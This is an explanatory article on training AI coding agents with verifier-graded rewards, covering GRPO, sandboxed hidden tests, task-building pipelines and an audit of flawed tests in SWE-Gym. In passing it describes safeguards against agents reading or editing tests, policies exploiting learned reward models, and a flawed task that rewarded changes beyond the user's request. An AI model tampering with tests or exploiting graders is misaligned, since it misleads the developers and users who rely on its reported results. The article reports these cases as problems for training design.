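# Training AI agents with verifiers: generating attempts, grading outcomes and rewarding steps

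## What happens in one pass of the training loop?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs commands, opens files or clicks through a website, reads what comes back and picks the next action. Developers now train many agents by trial and error. The model attempts a task, an automatic check grades the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Learning from rewards in this way is called reinforcement learning. When the reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as a set of software tests or a comparison with a known answer, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

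The name dates from late 2024, when *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) presented an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Until then, assistants had usually learned from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Tülu 3* replaced this model with a simple function that returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and used it on about 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. The paper described the method as a simplification of earlier work. Its gains were modest, with the smaller model improving from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of grade-school mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of grading errors, credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with making the approach popular. The company's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported a model whose accuracy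 on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on rule-checked rewards. Those models wrote a single answer to each question, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) formally treats as a task with one step. The method has since been applied to agents that take dozens of turns, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core technique for training them. With more steps, later results depend on earlier choices, and it is harder to tell which choice mattered.

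*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides the agent version of the loop into three stages: the agent generates an attempt, a verifier evaluates the outcome, and some form of process supervision scores the steps in between. The algorithm then updates the weights and the loop starts again. In an invented example, a small company keeps its invoicing program in a code repository, and a customer reports that the exported spreadsheet lacks its last row whenever the number of invoices is a multiple of 100. The agent has to fix the bug.

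### The attempt

The agent works inside an environment. Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, define an environment as the actions the model can take plus the context that determines what those actions do. For the invoicing bug, the environment is an isolated copy of an operating system with a command line and the repository from before anyone fixed the bug. Barber and Denain define a task as an environment plus a prompt and a grader. Here, the prompt is the customer's report.

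Researchers call the model being trained the "policy" because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on everything in its context. The software draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. Some of the tokens form commands, which the environment runs. Each command's output joins the context for the next turn.

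In one attempt at the invoicing bug, the policy might list the files and open the template that lays out the spreadsheet, which has no errors. It changes a logging setting and changes it back. It runs the repository's tests, which all pass because none covers the bug. Then it opens the module that splits long lists into pages of 100 and finds a loop that ends one row early when the last page is full. It corrects one comparison, exports 200 invoices to see whether the last row appears, and stops.

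The full record of the attempt is called a trajectory. Pu and colleagues write it as an alternating sequence of action tokens, which the policy produced, and environment tokens, which the tools returned. An attempt that doesn't stop naturally ends when it reaches its limit on turns or context. The terminal state is the state of the repository when the attempt ends.

The model's weights stay fixed while attempts are being collected. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which applies the training methods of coding agents to robots, separates collection, outcome processing and optimisation, and updates the model only between rounds of collection. An agent can react to an error message in the middle of an attempt, because the message is in its context, but any lasting change to the model comes only after the attempt is graded.

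### The grade

A verifier is anything that turns an attempt into a reward. Cao and colleagues list unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour of the code), compilers, database constraint checkers and stronger language models that grade against a written list of criteria. For the invoicing bug, the verifier might be a suite of twelve hidden tests. Two of them export exactly 100 and 200 invoices and fail on the original code. The other ten check that existing features still work.

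The tests have to stay out of the agent's reach, or it could read the expected results or edit the tests. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific and agentic work, describes the usual precautions. The developers keep the reference solution and the held-out tests out of the workspace, and they strip the repository's history so the agent cannot look up the real fix. Once the agent stops, the grading system puts the official test files in place, overwriting any changes the agent made to the visible tests, and runs them on the agent's code. The attempt succeeds only if the tests for the fix and the tests for existing behaviour all pass.

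That yields an outcome reward, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure and depends only on the final state. An attempt that went straight to the faulty loop gets the same reward as one that searched through thirty files first, if both leave the same code behind.

Some recipes reward partial success instead. In Hugging Face's tutorial *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)*, the reward is the fraction of hidden tests that the solution passes. This gives a finer signal but suits some tasks badly. In the invoicing example, an agent that changed nothing would pass ten of the twelve tests and receive a reward of 0.83. Pu and colleagues prefer an all-or-nothing reward, arguing that partial credit can reward an attempt whose whole approach is wrong.

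Some attempts can't be graded, for instance because the container crashed or the test runner produced unreadable output. *AgenticRoboRL* drops these attempts from training. Scoring them as zero would push the policy away from actions that had nothing to do with the failure.

### From grades to a weight update

A single reward of 1 carries little information, because the task may be so easy that every attempt succeeds, or this attempt may have been a rare lucky success. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from each reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update.

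An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Lambert and colleagues used, gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward to come. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) pointed out that this network is typically about as large as the policy and correspondingly expensive, and that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. Its replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), dispenses with the predictor. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of this group serves as the baseline:

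advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the invoicing bug and two of them pass. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. (Software that computes the standard deviation with seven in the denominator in place of eight arrives at +1.62 and −0.54; the pattern is the same.)

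The same success counts for more when it is rare:

| Passing attempts out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the outcome rewards provide no learning signal. Group sizes range from eight attempts per question in *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning* (2026) to sixteen in *DeepSeek-R1* and sixty-four in *DeepSeekMath*.

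The update makes each token that the policy wrote more probable in its context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Tool output stays in the context that the policy reads, but the algorithm masks it out of the training signal (*GEAR*, 2026). Otherwise the policy would learn to imitate output, such as a test runner's, that it doesn't need to produce.

GRPO also limits changes to the model in two ways. First, it compares each token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move further once the ratio passes a set limit. This matters when developers use a batch of attempts for several updates, because after the first update the policy differs slightly from the model that made the attempts. Second, it adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. Pu and colleagues make a single update per batch, so their ratio is always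 exactly 1 and only the penalty has any effect.

After the update, the new weights go to the machines that generate attempts, and the next pass begins. One pass changes the model only a little, so training takes many passes. In the main training run of *DeepSeek-R1*, each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. The run had 10,400 updates, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers.

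### Credit for single steps

In the outcome-only form of GRPO, every token of a trajectory gets the same advantage. In the successful attempt above, the correction to the loop gets +1.73, and so do the pointless change to the logging setting and the detour through the spreadsheet template. If a failed attempt found the right module but made a mistake in the last edit, the tokens for both steps get −0.58.

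Part of this error cancels out. Suppose that a given step is the same wherever it occurs and that every token counts equally. If all eight attempts open the template, the pushes on that step are two times +1.73 and six times −0.58, which sum to zero. If both successes and three of the failures open the paging module, that step receives a net +1.73, as it should. But if the logging detour happens to occur in one success and one failure, it receives a net +1.15, and the policy becomes a little more likely to change logging settings. More attempts would average out such coincidences, but attempts take a lot of compute, and a long trajectory has many steps that can be credited or penalized by chance.

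Working out which actions were responsible for a reward is the problem of credit assignment, in the definition of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). It is the main reason for wanting the loop's third stage, process supervision, in which the training system gives feedback on intermediate steps as well as on the result. The feedback may come from a process reward model, a network trained to score steps. Cao and colleagues write the combined reward as

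total reward = outcome reward + λ × (sum of the step rewards)

where λ is a number the developers choose to set the weight of the steps. Added up like this, the step rewards affect how whole attempts rank against each other. To move credit from one step to another within an attempt, the algorithm also has to keep the scores separate when it computes advantages, as a process-supervised variant in *DeepSeekMath* does.

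Process supervision is optional, and many recipes stop once they have graded the outcome. In rLLM, an open-source training library, step-wise advantages are a single setting in the configuration file, according to its guide *RL Training with AgentTrainer*. According to *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the dominant practice in collecting training trajectories for software agents is to use the tests only as a final check. DeepSeek used no learned reward models in its reasoning training, for either results or steps, because it had seen policies exploit such models in large runs and because retraining them takes computing power. *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning* gives a more technical reason for avoiding step rewards, which follows from the GRPO formula: a bonus for reaching an intermediate point changes the spread of rewards within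 a group by different amounts for easy and hard questions.

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards are enough for long tasks. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on software tasks with outcome rewards alone. Its score rose for 15 updates, then fell back to about where it began by update 20, while a version with process rewards improved over all 30. Pu and colleagues gained 16.6 points with outcome rewards alone on the same benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. They appear to have started from the same model. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different training data and settings, but it suggests that the setup of the outcome-only run contributed to the collapse.

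### The same grader outside training

Benchmarks also use test suites and other verifiers, but to measure a finished model rather than train it. The agent attempts the invoicing bug, the hidden tests return a pass or a failure, and the result goes into an average, but the model's weights don't change. Barber and Denain found that the same environments are used for both training and benchmarking, although an employee of one company that builds them estimated that it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training. A benchmark score means little if the model has trained on the benchmark's tasks, so Lambert and colleagues searched for and removed overlaps between their training data and their evaluation sets.

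A verifier can also choose among finished answers when someone uses the agent. A programmer with a new bug has no hidden tests for it, but the agent can still produce eight candidate fixes, and a separate model can pick the one that looks most likely to be right. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) covers DeepSWE, a coding agent that is trained with a reward based on tests and uses a verifier to rank its candidate answers at the time of use.

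The effect of a wrong grade depends on how the grade is used. On a benchmark, it makes a published score slightly too high or too low. When grades are used to choose among an agent's attempts, one programmer gets a worse fix than another the agent had produced. In training, the algorithm converts the wrong grade into an advantage, which it applies to every token of the attempt when updating the model's weights. The updated model then generates the next round of attempts.

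## How are attempts generated, and which of them carry a learning signal?

The invoicing bug is made up, but developers build real training tasks like it from the public history of open-source projects. Many of these projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report bugs in posts called issues. A programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that often contains both the fix and new tests for it. The issue can serve as the prompt, the fix as a reference solution and the tests as the grader.

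### Building a task from a code change

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how software from Alibaba's Qwen Team makes the conversion. The software splits the pull request into two patches (lists of changed lines), one with the fix and one with the tests. It restores the repository to its state before the fix and builds a container, an isolated environment with everything the project needs to run. It also writes a script that runs the tests and returns a pass or a fail. The script must return a fail when only the test patch is applied and a pass when both patches are. If it doesn't, an AI agent repairs it.

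Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both and check that existing features still work. The invoicing task has two fail-to-pass tests and ten pass-to-pass tests.

Getting old code to run is the laborious part of building software tasks for training. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented the first public training environment with real GitHub issues, runnable code and tests. They collected 64,689 issues from 358 Python repositories but made working containers for only 2,438 of them, from 11 repositories. This took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours, and the containers fill 6 terabytes. The average task has about 340,000 lines of code, and the reference fix edits about 70 of them. Later pipelines automate most of this work. *GLM-5* (2026),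 a report on a large model trained for software work, describes more than 10,000 such environments in nine programming languages.

A working container can still produce unreliable grades. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied, mostly because of calls to outside services or rounding differences. This step and filters for quality and size cut the collection from 21,336 tasks to 7,249. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) graded the 500 reference fixes of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions. Fifteen fixes got inconsistent verdicts, 11 of them when the network was blocked. Amazon's system now checks before training that each reference fix passes and an empty patch fails. Two of the benchmark's tasks failed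 this check because the empty patch passed. These checks catch broken graders, but they can't rule out tests that reject a different valid fix or accept a wrong one.

### Running the attempts

Each attempt gets its own sandbox, a running copy of the task's container. In the process Yan and colleagues describe, the agent works in the sandbox until it stops. The training system then extracts the agent's changes as a patch and applies them in a second sandbox made from the same container. It runs the official tests there, sends the reward to the training algorithm, and deletes both sandboxes.

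Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single job at DeepSeek may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. One unit of about 160 machines serves about three million sandboxes a day and has run over 380,000 at once. It can hold so many because most are idle at any moment. In the runs Amazon sampled, a sandbox spent 74–91% of its lifetime waiting for the model to produce the next action.

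Generating attempts also takes most of the training time. *PEARL* (2026) found that generation took 81.8% of the run time in an experiment with an eight-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench tasks, even though generation had four times as many GPUs (the processors that run the model) as the weight updates.

### Learning from slightly outdated attempts

Some attempts take far longer than others. Suppose seven attempts at the invoicing bug finish within ten minutes and the eighth runs for an hour. A system that waits for all eight leaves most of its GPUs idle for fifty minutes. The documentation for the training framework Uni-Agent, *Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommends asynchronous training for agents, in which some machines generate attempts while others update the weights, and neither group waits for the other.

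Collecting attempts and updating the weights then no longer strictly alternate. An attempt may begin under one version of the weights and end under another, and the policy may have changed again by the time the training algorithm uses the result. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a 552-billion-parameter model, describes a system that can interrupt an attempt at any token, update the weights and let the new version continue from the same point.

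Outdated attempts are a problem because the algorithm uses them to estimate how well the current policy behaves. A command's probability may fall from 0.5 under the old weights to 0.05 under the new ones, so its result matters little for what the policy now does. *GLM-5* records which versions of the weights produced each attempt and discards the attempt if the oldest version is too far behind the current one. In the remaining attempts, it compares each token's current probability with its probability at the time of generation and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a set range around 1. DeepSeek likewise limits the proportion of outdated data and ignores tokens that are too old.

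Asynchronous collection also fills the early batches mostly with short attempts, because they finish first. DeepSeek can discard some of them so that the model doesn't develop too strong a bias towards short attempts.

Like *AgenticRoboRL*, *GLM-5* excludes attempts that failed because the sandbox broke down. If more than half of a group's attempts are valid, it fills the gaps with copies of them; otherwise it drops the group. DeepSeek treats a crash as a failed attempt when the agent caused it, for example by deleting system files, since the agent can learn not to do that.

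### When every attempt gets the same reward

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give the probability of a uniform group, in which all attempts pass or all fail and every advantage is therefore zero. If each attempt passes independently with probability q, then for a group of G attempts it is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

The first term is the chance that all attempts in a group pass, and the second is the chance that all fail. With a 5% success rate and eight attempts per group, the second term is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, so the reward provides no learning signal for about two-thirds of the groups.

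| Chance that one attempt passes | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 | Uniform groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task the model solves 95% of the time provides as little learning signal as one it solves 5% of the time.

*Selective Rollout* (Zhai and Wang, 2026) counted how often every attempt in a group had the same outcome in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Out of 100 groups of eight attempts, all eight failed in 25 groups and all eight succeeded in 14. The proportion of these uniform groups stayed near 40% during training. Generating attempts took about 95% of the training time.

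These groups can also weaken the update from the other groups, because the algorithm averages over all attempts in a batch. An attempt with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If half of the attempts have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be without them.

A group whose attempts all pass or all fail can still have a small effect if the recipe penalizes drift from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 mathematics problems on which a small model had either passed or failed all 512 attempts. The drift penalty dominated the update on these problems, so the update held the policy close to the reference model without improving it.

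### Getting more mixed groups

Developers can choose tasks of medium difficulty. Golubev and colleagues did this halfway through training by removing tasks that the model had solved about two-thirds of the time and those it had never solved. But in *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) point out that two tasks with the same pass rate can diverge as the model improves, with one becoming too easy while the other starts to produce a mix of passes and failures. They first train on a small part of the task pool, measure every task's pass rate before and after, and favour the tasks that are likely to produce such a mix. On mathematics and logic problems, this led to higher accuracy than picking tasks at random.

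Tasks with no successes are harder to judge, because they may be difficult or broken. *The Verification Horizon* found that they included a much larger share of low-quality tasks, such as ones with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the request. Removing every task with no successes saves attempts but also loses the hard, valid tasks the model has most to learn from. *GLM-5* keeps some reasoning problems that its predecessor consistently failed, if stronger models can solve them.

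Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. At a 5% success rate, going from eight to sixteen attempts reduces the share of groups in which every attempt has the same outcome from 66% to 44%. But it also doubles the compute used on every task, including those where eight attempts would have produced both successes and failures.

Another remedy, called dynamic sampling, is to generate more groups than the update needs and keep only the mixed ones. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training models to write database queries, draws up to twelve times as many candidate tasks as it needs, makes sixteen attempts at each and keeps the groups in which the rewards differ. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and web search, also replaces uniform groups. Dynamic sampling keeps the batch full of useful attempts and avoids computing updates from useless ones, but generating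 the discarded attempts still takes compute. At a 5% success rate, it takes about three groups of eight attempts to get one mixed group.

Zhai and Wang avoid some of that computation by stopping some groups early. After ten steps, their system compares the action sequences of the group's eight attempts and abandons the group if they are nearly identical. Training finished 10.7% sooner, and success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points. In a test on 100 groups, the system stopped 21, including four it should have kept because their rewards would have been mixed.

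Partial credit can also produce different rewards within a group in which no attempt fully succeeds. Mehta and colleagues reward the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that an attempt passes, but give zero if it breaks any pass-to-pass test. In the invoicing example, a patch that corrects the export of 100 invoices but not of 200 would get 0.5. Changing nothing would get 0, whereas it would get more than 0 if the reward were the fraction of all twelve tests passed. Pu and colleagues' objection to partial credit still applies.

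### Three ways to use graded attempts

The simplest method is to discard the failed attempts and fine-tune the model to reproduce, token by token, those that passed the tests. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%.

Training on successful attempts worked less well when the successes were the model's own. After the researchers added 868 of these to the training data, the score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of mostly easier tasks, fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. With a more restrictive agent program, two rounds of self-training raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 7.0% to 10.0%, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 0.7 points. One difficulty is that easy tasks produce most of the successes. If a model attempts two tasks ten times each, and solves the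 first 90% of the time and the second 10%, about nine of the ten training examples will come from the task it can already do. Pan and colleagues got slightly better results by keeping at most two successes per task.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses failures as well. It takes pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(success) ÷ p_ref(success)) − log(p(failure) ÷ p_ref(failure))])

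Here p is the probability that the policy assigns to the attempt, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The policy and the reference start out identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the successful attempt becomes more probable relative to the failed one. A task on which every attempt fails gives no pairs, so DPO, like GRPO, gets no learning signal from uniform results.

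DPO and fine-tuning on successes can both work from a fixed collection of attempts. Online reinforcement learning, the loop described in the previous section, keeps generating new attempts with the updated model. This takes more compute, but the training data change as the model improves, so the model can get feedback on mistakes it has only begun to make and can start to succeed at tasks it used to always fail.

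Golubev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open 72-billion-parameter model, on its own successful attempts and then trained it online. The model initially scored 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on 6,548 successful attempts raised the score to 20.5%. Online training with ten attempts per task raised it to 35.7%, and a second stage with harder tasks and room for longer attempts raised it to 39.0%.

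### Hints after failure: Agent-RLVR

When a model always fails a task, a hint may help it succeed for the first time. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Scale AI using 817 software environments, many from SWE-Gym, and the same 72-billion-parameter model. The agent followed a fixed procedure of locating the code to change and then writing a patch.

The model first attempted the tasks without help, and unit tests graded its patches. For each failure, a teacher model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received the issue, the reference fix and the error output. The teacher wrote a hint containing a plan, an explanation of the error and the likely place to make the change. The model then tried again with the hint. On average, hints raised the number of successful attempts from 138 out of 817 (16.9%) to 165 (20.3%).

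The researchers matched each success with an unhinted failure on the same task. Their final collection had 8,186 attempts, including some that the teacher produced itself. They fine-tuned the model on a fifth of the successes to teach it the format, then ran DPO once over the whole collection. The model received no hints during evaluation.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% (±2.5) |
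| Fine-tuning on successes only | 20.8% (±3.5) |
| DPO without hinted attempts | 19.8% |
| DPO with hinted attempts | 22.4% (±3.6) |

The 13-point improvement over the untrained model is well outside the uncertainty, but the evidence for differences between methods is much weaker. The version with hints solved only 13 more of the benchmark's 500 tasks (2.6 points) than the version without them, although Da and colleagues call hints critical. It beat fine-tuning on successes by eight tasks. Both differences could be due to chance, whether the ± figures are standard deviations, as labelled, or 95% margins of error for a single test on 500 tasks, which they closely match. The version without hints also left out the hinted data, so it may have had fewer pairs to learn from.

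When the model had 32 tries at each task, it solved 38.4% of the tasks at least once after training with hints and 34.2% after training without them, which suggests that hints widened the range of tasks it could solve. But fine-tuning on successful attempts made with hints gave a score of only 16.8%, four points lower than fine-tuning on successful attempts made without them. The researchers suspect that the model became too dependent on the wording of the hint prompt.

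The model also never generated new attempts after the DPO update, so the results don't show whether hints would keep helping or become unnecessary as it improved. Da and colleagues expected online training to do better. Golubev and colleagues reached 39.0% with the same base model, which supports that expectation, particularly since fine-tuning on successes gave almost the same score in both projects (20.5% and 20.8%). However, Golubev and colleagues had almost nine times as many tasks and an agent that could explore the repository freely, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the whole difference.

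### A production recipe from 2026

By 2026, the leading recipes had changed mainly in scale and in who builds the tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses a standard sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a final stage in which more than 40 teacher models guide the student token by token. It claims no new training algorithm and attributes essentially all of its gains to better tasks and environments.

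AI agents build the coding tasks from public repositories and records of earlier coding sessions. One agent checks that a project can run in a container, chooses a starting point in its history and designs a sufficiently complex change, with criteria for the new behaviour and the existing features. Another agent installs the software, writes the tests and removes anything that could reveal the solution. Several agents then attempt the task, and an inspector reads their trajectories to look for errors, loopholes and mismatches between the instructions and the tests. If the inspector finds a problem, a repair agent corrects the task, adjusts criteria that are too easy or too hard, and sends the task back for another check. DeepSeek also trains the model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

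The resulting model solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. This benchmark is unrelated to the coding agent also called DeepSWE. Mehta and colleagues report that its reference solutions add 668 lines on average, while those in the SWE-bench test set edit about 33. They also used the benchmark to measure a much smaller training run, which made a single pass over 1,700 expert-written tasks with a group of eight attempts per task. That run raised the open model Kimi K2.7 Code from 31.0% to 43.4%.

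## What does a passing test suite show about a code change?

When a patch for the invoicing bug passes all twelve hidden tests, the program has given the expected results on twelve chosen runs. The two fail-to-pass tests cover the reported bug, and the ten pass-to-pass tests cover existing features. Passing them is only indirect evidence that the program handles other inputs correctly.

Training treats a passing test suite as showing that the whole patch is correct, because the patch then receives a reward of 1. Yet before developers add a task to a training collection, they usually check only that its tests fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, point out that this check shows the reward is attainable. It doesn't show that every correct fix earns the reward, or that only correct fixes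 do. The check runs the tests on two versions of the program, while the model being trained will write thousands of others. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training coding agents, says that 15.3% of about 21,000 candidate tasks were rejected at this stage and describes the remaining tasks' tests and reference fixes as agreeing only weakly.

Both kinds of error could occur in the invoicing task. Suppose a hidden test calls a helper function that the original programmer added with the fix. The customer's report doesn't mention the function, so an agent that corrects the loop without adding it fails the test. This is a false negative, because the patch is correct. Now suppose a patch gets the last row right but crashes when there are no invoices to export, a case the original code handled. If no test exports an empty list, the patch passes, which is a false positive. In both cases the original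 code fails the tests and the reference fix passes them, so the admission check catches neither error.

### A rejected correct fix and an accepted wrong one

Zhang and colleagues looked for such errors in SWE-Gym, the public collection of 2,438 training tasks that Pan and colleagues built. One task comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test code without them. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission in Moto raises no error, whereas Amazon's own service raises a "resource not found" exception. To pass the hidden test, a patch must raise the exception with the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource." This message isn't in the issue, so a patch that raises the right exception with different wording fails. A nine-billion-parameter model failed all eight attempts, but passed seven out of eight after the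 researchers added a sentence stating the message to the issue.

One false positive was a patch to pandas, a library for working with tables of data. The patch passed every test but ignored an existing option, `into`, which lets the caller choose the type of dictionary a function returns. A short script revealed the mistake by giving the same output with the original code and the reference fix, but a different output with the patch. The model had produced six distinct patches that passed this task's tests, and five were wrong.

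### What the SWE-Gym audit found

The audit covered 2,265 tasks, excluding duplicates and tasks that didn't run. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined the fail-to-pass tests one assertion at a time. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as comparing a returned value with the expected one.

If either model suspected that an assertion could reject a correct fix, coding agents based on both models each wrote a patch to prove it. The patch had to follow the issue but differ from the reference fix in the suspicious detail. Each agent then ran the hidden tests on its patch. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model behind it considered the patch a reasonable reading of the issue. The models also reviewed each other's patches and debated the verdict on 374 tasks, mostly those where they disagreed or were unsure. This cleared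 171 tasks.

The models judged the assertions of 2,001 tasks and found that 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these verdicts involved behaviour that the issue doesn't request. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each contributed to about a fifth. The researchers repaired 184 tasks, nearly always by adding the missing requirement to the issue, and removed the other flawed tasks. They released the remaining 1,087 tasks as SWE-Gym-Verified.

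The flaws were concentrated in tasks that looked hard. To measure difficulty, Zhang and colleagues had the open model Qwen3.5-9B attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. These figures exclude flawed tasks that the researchers could repair; including them gives 83% and 28%. Labels from human annotators in an earlier project, which covered many of the same tasks, show a similar gap of 61% against 21%. So a developer who sees that a model never solves a task has good reason to suspect the tests.

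False positives were common at every level of difficulty. Among 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests of audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong under a conservative rule, and another 37.3% were undetermined. The rule counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect without seeing the tests or the reference fix, and a script showed that it changed behaviour that the reference fix preserved from the original code. The rule catches only patches that break something, so it misses those that repair only part of the reported bug.

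These verdicts rest on language models' judgment, although each comes with a test run. Two of the researchers checked 105 items without knowing the verdicts. Both judged that the issue and the repository left the tested detail open in all eight suspicious assertions from never-solved tasks, but in only 25 of 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. One researcher judged 10 of 15 supposed false positives to be wrong patches, and the other judged 12 to be wrong. If those proportions held throughout, 17–21% of passing patches would be confirmed as wrong instead of 26%, although some of the undetermined patches are presumably wrong too, which would raise the figure.

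### Why filtering by pass rate keeps the harmful flaws

Many recipes drop tasks that the model never solves. The 74% figure suggests that this removes many bad tests, but it only saves compute, because a task whose tests reject every attempt gives GRPO no learning signal and so doesn't change the policy. Flawed tasks affect the policy only when it sometimes solves them.

Zhang and colleagues traced both kinds of flawed task through three training runs on the original tasks:

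| Tasks whose tests reject correct fixes | Share of training tasks | Share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 16.6% | 19.5% |

Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups from flawed tasks. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the never-solved tasks with sometimes-solved ones. Groups in which every attempt failed fell from 20.7% to 8.3% of the total, but flawed tasks still supplied 19.9% of the mixed groups. Dynamic sampling has the same limitation because it selects groups whose rewards differ, whatever the reason.

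In one pandas task, some patches failed only because of how they worded a warning. The issue is a request to discourage a certain way of passing data to a function. It doesn't specify the warning's wording, but the hidden test requires the project's exact text. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the project's sentence, and four others failed only this test. A training update on this group would therefore teach the policy to guess the project's phrasing and would discourage patches that differed from the successful ones mainly in their wording.

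To see how often this happened, the researchers removed the flawed assertions from 20 sometimes-solved tasks and reran the tests on attempts that had received no reward. Thirty per cent of these attempts now passed. Of the 49 mixed groups on these tasks, 26 contained at least one attempt that now passed. In those groups, the difference between success and failure had depended partly on details that the issue didn't specify.

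A flawed task that the model almost never solves can also reinforce the wrong behaviour when the model does succeed. In another Moto issue, the user asks for one function to return its results in pages, but a test requires the same change to a second function that the issue doesn't mention. In 40 training attempts, 30 patches failed only the test of the second function. Only one patch changed both functions, and it alone earned the reward, so the update favoured doing more than the user had asked.

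### Does training on audited tasks help?

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on four sets of 512 tasks each. The original and audited sets had the same mix of difficulty and shared 314 tasks. A filtered set replaced the tasks in the original set that were never solved with tasks that were sometimes solved. A fourth set added tests to the audited tasks to catch false positives. The researchers trained the model three times on each set, with 80 updates per run, and tested the trained models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from a revised version of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks in several programming languages.

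| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% (±2.1) | 53.5% (±2.1) |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% (±2.1) | 51.4% (±3.0) |
| Audited | 62.6% (±1.1) | 56.2% (±1.3) |
| Audited, with extra tests | 62.6% (±1.0) | 57.3% (±3.7) |

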